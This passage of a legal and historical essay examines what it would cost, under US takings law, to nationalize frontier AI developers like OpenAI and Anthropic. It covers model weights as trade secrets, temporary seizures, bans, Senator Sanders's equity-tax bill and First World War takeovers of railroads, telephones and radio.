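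The argument from danger is weakest when Ackerman uses it to deny payment. Congress in 1946 was frightened enough of the atomic bomb to put the death penalty in the statute, yet it still promised just compensation for patents, fissionable material and any private plant that the Commission might condemn. Danger is a reason for the state to control a technology, and perhaps to own it, whoever built it, but it does not remove the previous owner's right to be paid. In 1946 that right cost the government very little because private owners had so little to take.

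## The law and the price of taking a private AI company

A government that wanted to take over OpenAI or Anthropic would first have to decide which assets to take. Several of the most important assets a frontier AI developer depends on belong to others.

| Asset | Who usually owns it | Whether the US government could take it |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | Founders, staff, investment funds and other companies, some of them foreign | Yes, at fair market value |
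| Model weights | The developer, though a partner may have a licence to use them | Probably, as trade secrets, with payment |
| Other trade secrets, such as training methods | The developer | Yes for code and documents, with payment; no for what people carry in their heads |
| Patents | The developer, other companies, universities | It can already use any patented invention and pay afterwards |
| Data centres and chips | Mostly cloud companies, landlords and lenders | Yes inside the United States, with payment to each owner |
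| Contracts | The developer and the other party | Yes for the developer's rights, but the other party may be free to leave |
| Staff | Nobody | No |

The simplest way to nationalize an AI company would be to take its shares. A company keeps its contracts, debts and property when its shareholders change, so a government that took all the shares would get the whole company in one step, including the lawsuits against it. Google DeepMind would be harder to take because it has no outside shareholders. It is part of Alphabet, Google's parent company, so the government would have to separate it from a search and advertising business that Congress presumably does not want to own.

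If the government took the shares of OpenAI or Anthropic, it would not own much computing power. OpenAI rents most of its compute from Microsoft, Oracle and other cloud companies, and Anthropic relies mainly on Amazon and Google. The government would take over the rental agreements, as the Atomic Energy Commission took over the Army's building leases. If Congress wanted the data centres as well, it would have to take them from some of the largest companies in the world, which also use them to serve banks, hospitals and government departments. Congress has no power to condemn data centres in other countries.

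Contracts have a similar limit, since a customer who can cancel may do so. Customers who lose their contracts because the state has taken their supplier usually get no compensation. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), a firm had a contract to buy steel plate cheaply, and the government requisitioned the steelmaker's whole output for 1918. The Supreme Court held that the government owed Omnia nothing because it had taken the steel and only frustrated the contract.

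Patents would cause much less trouble than they did in 1946. Under a federal statute dating from 1910, the government can use any patented invention without permission, and the owner can only sue for reasonable compensation. Musser (2026) writes in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that it is unclear whether the Constitution protects patents at all. A federal appeals court held in 2006 that a patent owner could not bring a constitutional claim over the government's infringement, and in 2018 the Supreme Court called patents "public franchises" that the executive branch can sometimes cancel.

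The government could not force the company's staff to keep working, because the Thirteenth Amendment forbids forced labour. The researchers who trained a model could resign on the day of the takeover. Congress can draft people into the armed forces, and during the Second World War it debated a civilian labour draft but never enacted one.

### Whether a president could act alone

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills a few hours before a strike was due to begin. Truman said the armed forces needed the steel, and he relied on his general powers as president and commander-in-chief because no statute authorised the seizure. The companies sued, and less than two months later, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that he had no power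 to seize the mills. The owners got their mills back, and the steelworkers went on strike.

In 1947 Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labour disputes and had rejected the idea, which counted heavily against Truman. Justice Robert Jackson wrote separately that a president's power is greatest when he acts with authority from Congress, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he acts against its will. Later courts have mostly followed his opinion. By Jackson's test, Truman's power had been at its greatest in the 1946 transfer, because section 9(a) of the Atomic Energy Act directed him to make it.

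No statute authorises a president to seize an AI company. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president put government orders ahead of private ones, but Congress let the Act's power to requisition property lapse in 1953. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that even a licensing system for AI models would need new legislation. It cites the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authority from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic importance. This conclusion applies more strongly to seizure, because taking over a company worth close to a trillion dollars is a much larger step than refusing it a licence.

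*Youngstown* might, however, protect an AI company less well than it protected the steel companies. A court can order the government to return a steel mill and easily check that it has. But officials who controlled an AI company for two months could copy its model weights, and a judge would struggle to confirm that nobody had kept a copy. The company would probably have to win an injunction within days to get much practical benefit.

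### What counts as property, and what it is worth

If Congress passed a law authorizing the takeover, the owners could dispute the price but probably could not stop it. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes and to take it only for "public use", but courts interpret that phrase broadly. In *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), the Supreme Court let a city condemn people's homes for a private development because the city expected it to help the local economy. Taking an AI company for national security would easily meet that standard.

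Fair market value is what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller at the time of the taking. It can include the value of a business as a going concern, and the property need not be something one can touch. In 1982 the Supreme Court of California held that the city of Oakland could in principle condemn a professional football franchise, the Raiders, to stop it moving to Los Angeles. (The city later lost on the ground that it was interfering with commerce between states, which would not be an obstacle for Congress.)

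Model weights are probably property too, but they fit poorly under copyright and patent law. Musser explains that copyright requires a human author, and weights come out of a mathematical training process. Patents require a clearly definable invention, and much of the progress in AI comes from better data, more computing power and know-how instead. That leaves trade secret law, which protects valuable commercial information only while it stays secret and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret.

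The main case on trade secrets is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984). Companies that wanted to sell a pesticide had to give their test data to the Environmental Protection Agency, which could use the data when it considered a competitor's product. Monsanto argued that this took its property. The Supreme Court agreed that trade secrets protected by state law are property under the Fifth Amendment, but it found a possible taking only for data that Monsanto submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the statute promised confidentiality. For data from other years, Monsanto could not reasonably have expected the agency to keep its secrets. The Court also refused to block the scheme in advance, since Monsanto could go through arbitration and then sue for payment.

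If Congress required AI companies to deposit their weights with a government laboratory for safety tests, without promising to keep them secret, it might weaken the companies' later claim to compensation. Musser reports that some legal scholars think the lack of a promise defeats the claim, while others think the government cannot make a company give up its property rights as a condition of a licence.

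*Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002) is the only case Musser found in which a court struck down a whole statute for taking trade secrets without payment. Massachusetts had required tobacco companies to report the ingredients of their cigarettes, which the state could publish. A federal appeals court ruled for the companies, but the two judges in the majority gave different reasons. One thought that publication would destroy the property completely, while the other applied a looser balancing test. Musser notes that Massachusetts had provided no way for the companies to claim compensation. That mistake seems easy for Congress to avoid, since it included a claims procedure in the 1946 Act.

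In these cases, governments wanted to use or publish a secret and leave the company in business. The government could do something similar with an AI model by demanding a copy of the weights for its own use. The developer would keep its model, its customers and most of its revenue, but would lose the right to deny the government access. Copies of frontier models are rarely sold, so a court would have little evidence for setting a price. If the government demanded every copy and forbade the company to train another model, the loss would be close to the value of the whole company.

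### Temporary control of a running business

A president or Congress might want to control an AI company only during an emergency. A short takeover could be surprisingly expensive under the reasoning of two Second World War cases on temporary takings.

In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the Supreme Court held that the owners of a laundry the Army had temporarily taken over could claim for the lost value of their customer routes, if a buyer would have paid for them. The Army took over the laundry, in Omaha, Nebraska, in November 1942 to wash soldiers' clothes. It kept most of the 180 or so employees and held the plant for more than three years. A jury awarded the owners rent of $70,000 a year and about $46,000 for damage to the machinery, but the owners also wanted payment for their customers, who had to go elsewhere. Usually a government that takes a building owes nothing for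 the business inside it, because the owner can reopen in another place. Kimball's owners could not sensibly buy a second laundry when the Army was going to return the first.

AI companies would have a larger claim of this kind than a laundry would. A leading model can be out of date within a year, and many business customers can switch to a rival by changing a few lines of code. After three years of working only for the government, a company might get back its offices and computers, but its product would be obsolete. The government could then owe nearly as much for taking the company temporarily as for buying it.

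*United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951) concerned who bears the losses of a business the government has seized. In May 1943, President Roosevelt ordered the seizure of coal mines to end a strike. The government flew flags over the mines and left the existing managers in charge as its agents. Pewee's mine lost money before the government returned it that October. The government called the seizure a formality, but the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that it was a real taking. Four of the five justices in the majority said that a government that takes over a business must bear the losses, just as it would keep the profits. The fifth, Justice Stanley Reed, thought the government should pay only for losses caused by its own orders. Pewee had lost $2,241.46 in this way, because of a ruling on miners' pay.

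The sum was small, but the disagreement would matter a great deal for OpenAI, which projects tens of billions of dollars in losses. On the four justices' view, the Treasury would have to cover the company's losses for as long as the government controlled it. On Reed's view, the shareholders would still bear the losses that the company would have made without the takeover. Since Reed's vote decided the case, his narrower view is probably the safer guide.

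### Banning private development without paying

Congress could also seize nothing and forbid companies to train or run frontier models. It did much the same in sections 4 to 7 of the 1946 Act, when almost no private company had a nuclear plant to close. The best precedent for doing this to an existing industry comes from gold mining. In October 1942 the War Production Board ordered most American gold mines to shut, hoping the miners would move to copper and other metals needed for the war. The owners later sued for their losses. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the Supreme Court held that the order was not a taking, because the government had never occupied or used the mines. The Court added that in wartime it had been reluctant to find that regulation required payment. Justice John Marshall Harlan dissented, arguing that an order to stop all mining amounted to a temporary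 taking whether or not the government used the mines.

Outside wartime, courts use a different body of law. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in *Pennsylvania Coal Co. v. Mahon* (1922) that a regulation becomes a taking if it "goes too far". In *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), which concerned a plan to build an office tower over Grand Central Terminal, the Supreme Court told judges to decide this by considering the economic effect on the owner, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and the character of the government's action. Under *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), a regulation that removes all economic use of a piece of land is almost always a taking. But the Court said in the same case that owners of ordinary commercial goods should expect that a new regulation might make those goods worthless. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), it had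 upheld a ban on selling eagle feathers, including legally acquired ones.

The economic effect of an AI ban would vary widely between companies. OpenAI and Anthropic would lose nearly everything, whereas Alphabet would lose one part of a profitable business. Investors' expectations are harder to judge. The industry grew up with very little regulation, and investors put in hundreds of billions of dollars on that basis. But Sam Altman of OpenAI told the Senate in May 2023 that the government should license powerful models, and executives at several companies have warned that their products could become extremely dangerous. Anyone who invested after that could hardly claim to be surprised by a licensing law. An outright ban might still surprise them, especially if the government removed private competitors to give itself a monopoly.

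The case closest in spirit to AI is a nuclear one. In the early 1970s the federal government encouraged Allied-General Nuclear Services to build a plant at Barnwell, South Carolina, that would extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. The company spent more than $200 million, but the government grew worried about the spread of nuclear weapons and prevented the plant from operating. In 1988 a federal appeals court held that the government owed the company nothing, because nobody has a right to use property in a way that endangers the public. This reasoning would help the government a great deal if the danger from frontier AI were as well established as the danger from plutonium.

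Congress therefore has a reasonable chance of banning private frontier AI without compensating the industry, but the outcome is uncertain because a permanent peacetime ban would go much further than the wartime closure of the gold mines. The mines stayed shut for less than three years, and their owners still had the gold. The government would have its strongest case in a real emergency. In *United States v. Caltex* (1952), the Supreme Court held that the government owed nothing for oil depots the Army had destroyed in Manila as Japanese troops approached. The government could probably rely on that case if it had to delete a dangerous model to stop an attack in progress, but it could not if it kept the model and used it.

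The cost of a ban also depends on when a developer acquires a legal interest in a model. Mark and Scher discuss this in connection with due process, the rule that the government must follow fair procedures before it deprives someone of property. They think courts are unlikely to find such an interest in a model that does not exist yet. Under *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), in which a college lecturer on a one-year contract claimed a right to be rehired, a person needs "a legitimate claim of entitlement", which is more than a hope. But Mark and Scher warn that money spent on a model before training starts could create an expectation that courts would protect. By the time training starts, the developer has usually written the code, designed the architecture and assembled the data. They also say, without analysing the point, that such spending might entitle the developer to compensation for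 a taking.

They advise Congress to state clearly at which stage an entitlement begins, and to issue licences that expire, so that no developer gets a permanent right. A company that already had a licence could probably insist on a hearing before losing it, as a Georgia driver did in *Bell v. Burson* (1971). In an emergency, the government could act first and hold the hearing afterwards, much as it can with diseased food.

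This suggests a cheaper version of the ban. Congress could leave existing models alone and prohibit private companies from training anything more powerful. The companies would keep their current weights and customers, and would mainly lose the chance to build something nobody yet owns. Their share prices would still fall sharply, because investors are paying largely for future models. But courts are used to regulations that disappoint investors, and would probably find this one much easier to uphold than an order to close.

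### Senator Sanders's plan to take half the stock

On 18 June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would transfer half the ownership of the largest AI companies to a public fund. He calls the transfer a one-time tax of 50 per cent, payable in shares. A seven-member commission would vote the shares. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* (2026).

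The tax would apply to any company with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI. Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity* explains that this includes data centres, computing infrastructure and advanced robotics as well as models. New companies would owe the tax when they reached the threshold. A company with other lines of business would have 90 days to split off its AI operations, with separate directors and no shared ownership. A company that failed to hand over the shares would still owe them, plus a $1 million penalty, which is tiny for companies of this size.

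Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion, which implies that the AI businesses are worth about $14 trillion. The estimate must include much more than OpenAI and Anthropic, presumably the AI operations of the large cloud and chip companies. A yearly dividend of 5 per cent would come to $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each American. Most AI companies do not pay dividends near that scale, so the fund would probably have to sell shares to pay it. Sanders told the Associated Press that the public would not lose money even if the AI boom collapsed (*Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI*, 2026). The government would not have paid for its shares, but the fund would still lose half of whatever the companies lost.

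Ilya Somin, a law professor at George Mason University, attacks both the plan and its justification in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms*. He says Sanders's appeal to collective knowledge would justify confiscating almost anything, even a refrigerator.

Somin argues that the plan is legally a taking, whatever Sanders calls it. Shares are private property, and a government that seized half of someone's house would have to pay for that half. In *Loretto v. Teleprompter Manhattan CATV Corp.* (1982), the Supreme Court found a taking when New York made a landlord accept a cable company's equipment on a small part of her roof. Somin accepts that the boundary between a tax and a taking can be unclear, but he thinks the bill is well over it because it would give the government control over the companies as well as money. Otherwise,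 Congress could take a house by calling the seizure a tax payable in land. Huddleston and DeHaven endorse this argument in *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety* (2026).

The best answer to Somin is that taxes are not normally takings, however high. The Supreme Court said so as recently as 2013, and in 1916 it upheld the federal income tax against a similar complaint. Congress could presumably tax the companies in cash, which they could raise by issuing new shares. A defender of the bill could argue that taking the shares directly only saves a step. But the 1916 decision left an exception for a tax so arbitrary that it is really confiscation, and the Court has rarely had to decide what qualifies.

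Glogower (2024) argues that the limits of Congress's taxing power should depend on how Congress passed a tax, who has to pay it, what it is based on and how severe it is, not on its formal label. Sanders's bill would do badly on at least two of those counts, since it would take half the equity of a fairly small group of companies. The Constitution also requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states according to population, and a tax on owning wealth may be direct. Brooks and Gamage, in *Drafting a Constitutional Wealth Tax*, think careful drafting can deal with this problem, partly through a fallback that would apportion the tax and then compensate poorer states. Even if they are right, their method would not settle whether Sanders's bill is a tax at all.

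Somin's argument is probably the stronger one, and *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) supports it more directly than *Loretto* does. A farm programme from the 1930s required raisin growers to hand part of their crop, 47 per cent in 2002–03, to a government committee to keep prices up. The Supreme Court held that this was a taking, although the growers kept a right to some of the proceeds and the government could have limited their sales without paying. The Court therefore seems unlikely to let the government take 50 per cent of a company in kind without compensation.

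The courts may never have to decide. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*, thought the bill unlikely to become law under Republicans, and TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* gave it "virtually no chance". TAG24 also points out that Norway's oil fund, which Sanders admires, limits itself to owning 10 per cent of any listed company. Norway's managers want a share of the profits, but Sanders also wants the power to block decisions, the part of his plan that most resembles nationalization.

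### The price of OpenAI and Anthropic

If the government did have to pay, the market would largely set the price. The Associated Press reported in June 2026 that investors had recently valued Anthropic at $965 billion. Black Engineer's *America's New AI and Quantum Tech Strategy* gives a March valuation of $852 billion for OpenAI and puts a 5 per cent stake at about $43 billion. OpenAI's price has probably risen since. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 29 September that the company was trying to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

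The table gives the price of a full purchase and of a 51 per cent stake under both assumptions about OpenAI. For comparison, it also gives the cost of the Manhattan Project, roughly $35 billion at today's prices.

| Purchase | OpenAI | Anthropic | Total | Total as a multiple of the Manhattan Project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All shares, OpenAI at $852 billion | $852 billion | $965 billion | $1,817 billion | 52 |
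| 51 per cent, OpenAI at $852 billion | $435 billion | $492 billion | $927 billion | 26 |
| All shares, OpenAI at $1.4 trillion | $1,400 billion | $965 billion | $2,365 billion | 68 |
| 51 per cent, OpenAI at $1.4 trillion | $714 billion | $492 billion | $1,206 billion | 34 |

The federal government spends about $7 trillion a year, so buying both companies would cost between a quarter and a third of its annual budget. The Manhattan Project built cities and factories for far less. The prices in the table are for companies that mostly rent their data centres, and they don't include the data centres themselves, the next round of training, or Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta.

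However, if the government paid $1.8 trillion for shares worth that much, it would be no poorer, and it could in theory resell them later. The net cost to the public would be any value the companies lost under state ownership, plus interest on the borrowing.

These prices are less certain than they look. Investors in a private company often buy preferred shares, which pay out before ordinary shares if the company does badly. A headline valuation applies the preferred price to every share, so it tends to overstate the value of the ordinary shares. A public listing would give a court a daily market price to use instead. Bearer-Friend and Polcz, in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, write that both companies have announced listings for the autumn of 2026 at about a trillion dollars each. In their view, investors accept such prices because they expect AI to move a vast amount of wealth from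 workers to shareholders. Prospect's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* is more doubtful, noting that both companies have struggled to make a profit and that many people in the industry distrusted the accounts when Anthropic reported a profitable second quarter.

A 51 per cent stake costs about half as much as the whole company and gives the government control. But if the government used that control to cut off customers, give the best models to the armed forces, or stop releasing products, it could reduce the value of the remaining 49 per cent. Those shareholders would argue that the government had taken their shares too, and it might end up paying for much of the company anyway.

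### When the threat of seizure lowers the price

Shares in an AI company would fall once investors expected a takeover on bad terms. A government might be tempted to threaten seizure for a few months and then buy at the lower price. The law is meant to prevent this. In *United States v. Virginia Electric & Power Co.* (1961), which concerned land for a federal dam, the Supreme Court said that a court must ignore any fall in value caused by the prospect of the taking, once the government was committed to the project. The owners of an AI company would therefore ask a judge to use the price from before the threats.

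The rule also works against owners. If a company's price rises because people expect the government to buy it, the government does not have to pay the increase. In *United States v. Cors* (1949), the Court let the government pay less than the going rate for a tugboat because the government's wartime demand had raised tug prices.

This rule would be difficult to apply to an AI company because many other things move its price. Suppose that OpenAI's valuation fell by half in a year when a rival released a better model, interest rates rose, Congress passed a safety law and the president talked about nationalization. The rule would clearly cover only the loss caused by the president's talk. A real regulation reduces what any buyer would pay, so to recover the loss caused by the safety law, the owners would have to prove that Congress passed it in order to buy the company cheaply. Judges are usually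 reluctant to accuse Congress of that. The owners could point to how the price moved on the days of particular announcements, but this would still give an estimate.

The rule also protects only people whose property the government eventually takes. The Supreme Court held in *Danforth v. United States* (1939) that changes in value caused by plans for a government project are part of owning property. Investors who sold in a panic would have no claim if the takeover never happened. A president could therefore do considerable damage to an AI company just by threatening to seize it, and the government would not have to compensate its shareholders.

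### Foreign investors

Foreigners own a significant part of both OpenAI and Anthropic. SoftBank of Japan is one of OpenAI's largest shareholders, and MGX, an investment company from Abu Dhabi, has also put money into it. Anthropic's investors include GIC, which manages reserves for the government of Singapore, and the Qatar Investment Authority. The closest equivalent to these investors in 1946 was Fermi's group, which had a patent on slow neutrons.

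Foreign investors would mostly have the same rights as Americans. In *Russian Volunteer Fleet v. United States* (1931), a Russian company claimed payment for ships under construction that the US government had requisitioned during the First World War. The Supreme Court held that the Fifth Amendment protects friendly foreigners as well as citizens, even though the United States did not then recognise the Soviet government. If Congress paid fair market value for everyone's shares, foreign investors would have little else to claim.

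Treaties would matter more if American courts awarded nothing, for instance because they accepted Sanders's transfer as a tax or a ban as an ordinary regulation. A foreign investor's protection depends on its home country. Singapore's free trade agreement with the United States, in force since 2004, lets an investor take the American government to international arbitration. It requires payment of fair market value as of just before the expropriation, excluding any change in price caused by news of the plan. SoftBank would have to rely on a 1953 treaty of friendship and commerce, which also requires just compensation, but the Japanese government would have to bring the case at the International Court of Justice. Abu Dhabi and Qatar had no investment treaty with the United States when their funds first bought in.

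Even an investor with a good treaty might not collect. Recent American investment agreements let each government take any measure that it considers necessary for its essential security, and a government that had just nationalized AI would certainly invoke this exception. Lawyers disagree about whether the exception removes the duty to pay or only allows the measure. The agreements also usually let the two countries' tax authorities jointly block a claim that a tax is an expropriation. As of 2024, the United States had never lost an investor arbitration. But American companies own a great deal of property abroad, and other governments could cite the American example to justify taking some of it.

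## Earlier takeovers of technologies built by private firms

During the First World War, the United States government took over the railroads, the telephone and telegraph lines and the radio stations, nearly all of which private companies had built, and gave most of them back within three years. Britain bought its telegraph companies in 1870 and kept them for more than a century. These cases are a rough test of whether a private origin makes a takeover harder to carry out or sustain. By contrast, the American government built the synthetic rubber plants of the Second World War itself and still sold them.

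### Railroads and telephones in the First World War

In August 1916 Congress put a clause in an army spending law that let the president take over transport systems in wartime. By December 1917 freight trains were backed up for miles outside the eastern ports. The railroads had tried to coordinate their traffic, but they were rivals, and the antitrust laws discouraged them from pooling it. On 28 December President Woodrow Wilson took control of most of the country's railroads and put his Treasury secretary, William McAdoo, in charge. Wilson acted under the 1916 law, whereas Truman had no statute to rely on when he seized the steel mills in 1952.

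The railroad companies kept title to their lines, and the government in effect rented them. Under the Federal Control Act of March 1918, the government paid each company a yearly sum equal to its average annual operating income for the three years to June 1917. These payments totaled about $900 million a year. Congress promised to return the railroads within 21 months of a peace treaty.

McAdoo's managers sent freight by the shortest route, shared terminals and wagons between companies, and ordered locomotives to standard designs. The congestion eased in the spring of 1918, although better weather helped. McAdoo raised freight rates by more than a quarter, but he also raised wages, and costs kept climbing through 1919 without another general rate increase. The Treasury lost about $1.1 billion in 26 months, some of which was effectively a subsidy to shippers. Private managers would have faced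 the same inflation, so it is hard to say how much of the loss came from federal control.

McAdoo asked Congress for five more years of federal control, and the railroad unions wanted the government to buy the lines. Congress refused both, and the companies got their railroads back on 1 March 1920, under stricter regulation and with a guaranteed income for the first six months.

The telephone takeover had a much weaker military rationale. A joint resolution of July 1918 let the president run any telegraph, telephone, cable or radio system for the rest of the war, with just compensation. The House had passed it by 222 votes to 4 (Voteview, *65th Congress > House > Vote 178*). Wilson put the telephone and telegraph lines under the Post Office from 1 August. The Postmaster General, Albert Burleson, had wanted government ownership of them for years before the war.

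Burleson left the companies' managers in place. His contract with American Telephone and Telegraph (AT&T), which owned most of the telephone system, covered the company's interest payments and usual dividend. He then introduced a charge of $5 to $15 for connecting a new telephone and raised long-distance rates. In April 1919 telephone operators in New England went on strike over pay and shut down most of the service there for six days. By then the war had been over for five months, and the higher prices and the strike had made government control of the telephones unpopular. Congress voted in July to end the arrangement, and the companies had their property back by 1 August. The Treasury paid roughly $13 million to cover the losses.

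In both cases the owners kept their shares, their legal title and usually their managers, and the law promised them payment. When the war ended, Congress would have had to act to keep the property, and the companies were ready to take it back.

### The Navy takes over radio

Radio is the closest of these cases to AI. The technology was young and changing quickly, it had military and commercial uses, and foreigners controlled the leading American company. By 1912, American Marconi, a subsidiary of British Marconi, was the only important firm still running radio services in the United States, according to *Attempts to Establish a United States Government Radio Monopoly*, a chapter of an official history of the Navy's communications (Howeth, 1963). During the First World War, the US Shipping Board asked the company for an affidavit that Americans owned more than half its stock, and it could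 not provide one.

Private inventors and companies had done most of the work on radio, but the Navy was by far their largest customer for shipboard equipment. According to FoundSF's *Navy Contracts and Expansion at Federal During World War I*, the Navy asked for better equipment than anyone could yet make to push its suppliers.

Josephus Daniels, the Secretary of the Navy, wanted a state monopoly on radio before the United States entered the First World War. In December 1916 he asked Congress to buy every commercial station within two years and to license no more of them. He complained of interference between stations, duplicated effort and poor discipline among operators, and he argued that the government needed to hold the stations before any sign of hostilities. A more limited bill, introduced by Joshua Alexander, chairman of the House committee on merchant shipping, proposed letting the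 Navy buy coastal stations from willing sellers and carry commercial messages in competition with private firms.

Edward Nally, who ran American Marconi, objected that the government could fix his company's prices while undercutting them with its own. He also pointed out that the bill provided for a "reasonable" price but did not specify who would decide it. Arthur Kennelly of Harvard, the president of the Institute of Radio Engineers, warned that peacetime regulation could become confiscation. The committee was still considering the bill when the United States broke off relations with Germany in February 1917. On 30 March Daniels wrote to Wilson that the danger from private stations "should be removed for all time".

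The Radio Act of 1912 let the president close or use private stations in wartime, with just compensation. On 7 April 1917, the day after Congress declared war, the Navy took control of them all. It kept the stations it needed and closed the rest. A later order had equipment removed from the closed stations, according to CIMSEC, a maritime security think tank.

Radio service under the Navy seems to have worked well. Before the war, a powerful station ran at no more than 350 kilowatts. According to *Radio Telegraphy*, by the Navy's Bureau of Engineering, the Navy opened a station of about 500 kilowatts at Annapolis in September 1918 and began one of 1,000 kilowatts in France, which it finished after the war. The bureau also reports that the Navy stopped using spark transmitters for long distances and found no case of a ship delayed for lack of radio equipment. The bureau was describing its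 own work, but the results are fairly concrete.

The bureau credits much of this to private firms. It decided to rely on existing companies and their engineers because it thought starting a new organisation would take too long. General Electric developed the best of the new transmitters, the Alexanderson alternator, and installed it at a Marconi station in New Jersey. Rival companies owned the patents on the most useful kind of vacuum tube, so none could legally make it without the others' permission. The government protected manufacturers from patent suits, which allowed several of them to make it. The wartime record is therefore better evidence for large government orders and shared patents than for government ownership.

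In addition to using its temporary powers, the Navy bought the stations and patents of the Federal Telegraph Company of California, its main supplier of long-distance transmitters, in May 1918. It paid $1.6 million for the stations, according to the encyclopedia article *Federal Telegraph Company*. The company's president killed himself the following year after being accused of arranging to profit personally from the sale.

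The Navy then turned to American Marconi, which leased radio sets to shipowners. In *Procurement and Installation of Radio Equipment During World War I* (1963), Howeth describes how Stanford Hooper, who headed the Navy's radio division, persuaded the Shipping Board to let the Navy equip its new ships. The stated reason was to keep the Board's orders from interfering with military ones, but Howeth says the real motive was to weaken Marconi and help Daniels get his monopoly. When the Navy later offered to buy the leased sets on 330 ships, Marconi refused to sell unless the Navy also bought its coastal stations. Daniels agreed, and the sale closed on 30 November 1918, nineteen days after the armistice.

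By December the Navy owned all but sixteen of the country's commercial shore stations, according to the New York Herald's *Navy's Control of Radio a Big Factor in War* (1918). Marconi still owned four high-power transoceanic stations.

### Why Congress refused the Navy a monopoly

Owning the stations did not give the Navy a monopoly. Once the president's wartime powers ended, Marconi could build new stations and lease new sets to ships. Daniels needed Congress to forbid this, much as it forbade private plutonium plants in 1946.

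The new bill came before Alexander's committee on 12 December 1918. *Radio Control By Government Urged in Bill*, a press report from November, had described the Navy officials' argument that the government needed a practical monopoly to carry out international agreements and protect its messages to the fleet. Daniels told the committee about the Navy's wartime network and praised its foresight in buying the stations.

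Nearly every other witness on the last day of the hearings was against him. Marconi led the opposition, with help from equipment manufacturers and a pressure group called the National Wireless Association. The newspaper report *Witnesses Oppose Radio Control Bill* describes one exception, a student of electro-physics from New Jersey who thought that government ownership would encourage invention and treat inventors more fairly. His point was reasonable, since the industry was full of patent lawsuits.

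Amateurs gave the opposition voters in almost every congressional district, which Marconi could not do. Thousands of them had built their own sets before the war, and many had then served as military operators. The American Radio Relay League, their largest association, had supported the bill of 1917. It fought this one because it would have ended amateur radio, and it asked amateurs' families to write to Congress on behalf of men who were still overseas. The Navy offered an amendment that satisfied many amateurs, but only after the letters had reached Congress.

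Daniels had also annoyed the committee by buying private stations with money meant for the war after it declined to approve their purchase in 1917. The purchases were supposed to make a monopoly inevitable, but they became an argument against it. George Edmonds, a Pennsylvania Republican, told Daniels that he had taken over the commercial systems "without the consent of Congress".

On 16 January 1919 the committee voted unanimously to drop the bill. Howeth attributes this largely to the elections of November 1918, in which the Republicans won both houses. But the new Congress had not yet met, and Alexander, a Democrat and the author of the earlier bill, still chaired the committee. The election probably showed his party how unpopular wartime controls had become, and the unanimous vote suggests that the bill had lost Democratic as well as Republican support. The end of the war had also removed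 the Navy's best argument for it.

Daniels tried again in July 1919, asking for a Navy monopoly over ship-to-shore and international radio, but Congress did not act. That month Wilson approved returning the remaining private stations on 1 March 1920, the same day the railroads were to be returned. The Navy kept the coastal stations it had bought, and Congress let it carry commercial messages where private companies did not provide adequate service.

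### How the Radio Corporation of America began

After the bill failed, most Navy officers gave up on state ownership but still wanted the British out of American radio. Their chance came when British Marconi offered General Electric about $3 million for 24 Alexanderson alternators, a type of radio transmitter, plus another $1 million towards their development, and wanted exclusive use of the design. Hooper feared that the deal would let Britain control long-distance radio as it already controlled undersea cables.

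According to Howeth's *The Navy and the Radio Corporation of America* (1963), Hooper and Rear Admiral William Bullard, the Navy's director of communications, met General Electric's directors in New York in April 1919 and asked them not to sell the alternator. Bullard told one of the directors, Owen Young, that Wilson was personally concerned. The extent of Wilson's involvement is uncertain because nobody looked into it until 1929, when he and Bullard were both dead. The directors agreed, although the company had spent over $1 million on the alternator and now had no buyer for it.

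The officers and General Electric then drafted a charter for a new American radio company. The Navy would urge Congress to give the new company a monopoly on long-distance radio, and a naval officer would attend its board meetings. Because the agreement appeared to create a monopoly, Daniels refused to sign until he had talked to colleagues in the Cabinet and Congress. General Electric went ahead without him and bought out the British shareholders of American Marconi, who sold partly because they believed Congress might otherwise legislate against foreign control.

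The Radio Corporation of America (RCA) was formed on 17 October 1919. It took over American Marconi's stations, patents and staff, and for most employees only the employer's name changed. RCA's rules barred foreigners from the board and limited them to 20 per cent of the voting stock. Bullard attended board meetings as the government's representative. The government had removed foreign control from the main American radio company without taking any shares, but it had needed a willing American buyer and the threat of a new law.

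The Navy soon regretted some of the results. Through agreements with General Electric, AT&T and later Westinghouse, RCA gained control of most of the important radio patents. It refused to sell vacuum tubes to competing radio companies, or to shipowners who did not use its equipment or its repair service. In January 1921 Hooper warned Young that this policy would eventually make the Navy withdraw from its agreements. RCA relaxed its terms slightly in 1922. Bullard attended 29 of the 32 board meetings held after his appointment, but his presence prevented neither RCA's control of the patents nor its restrictions on sales.

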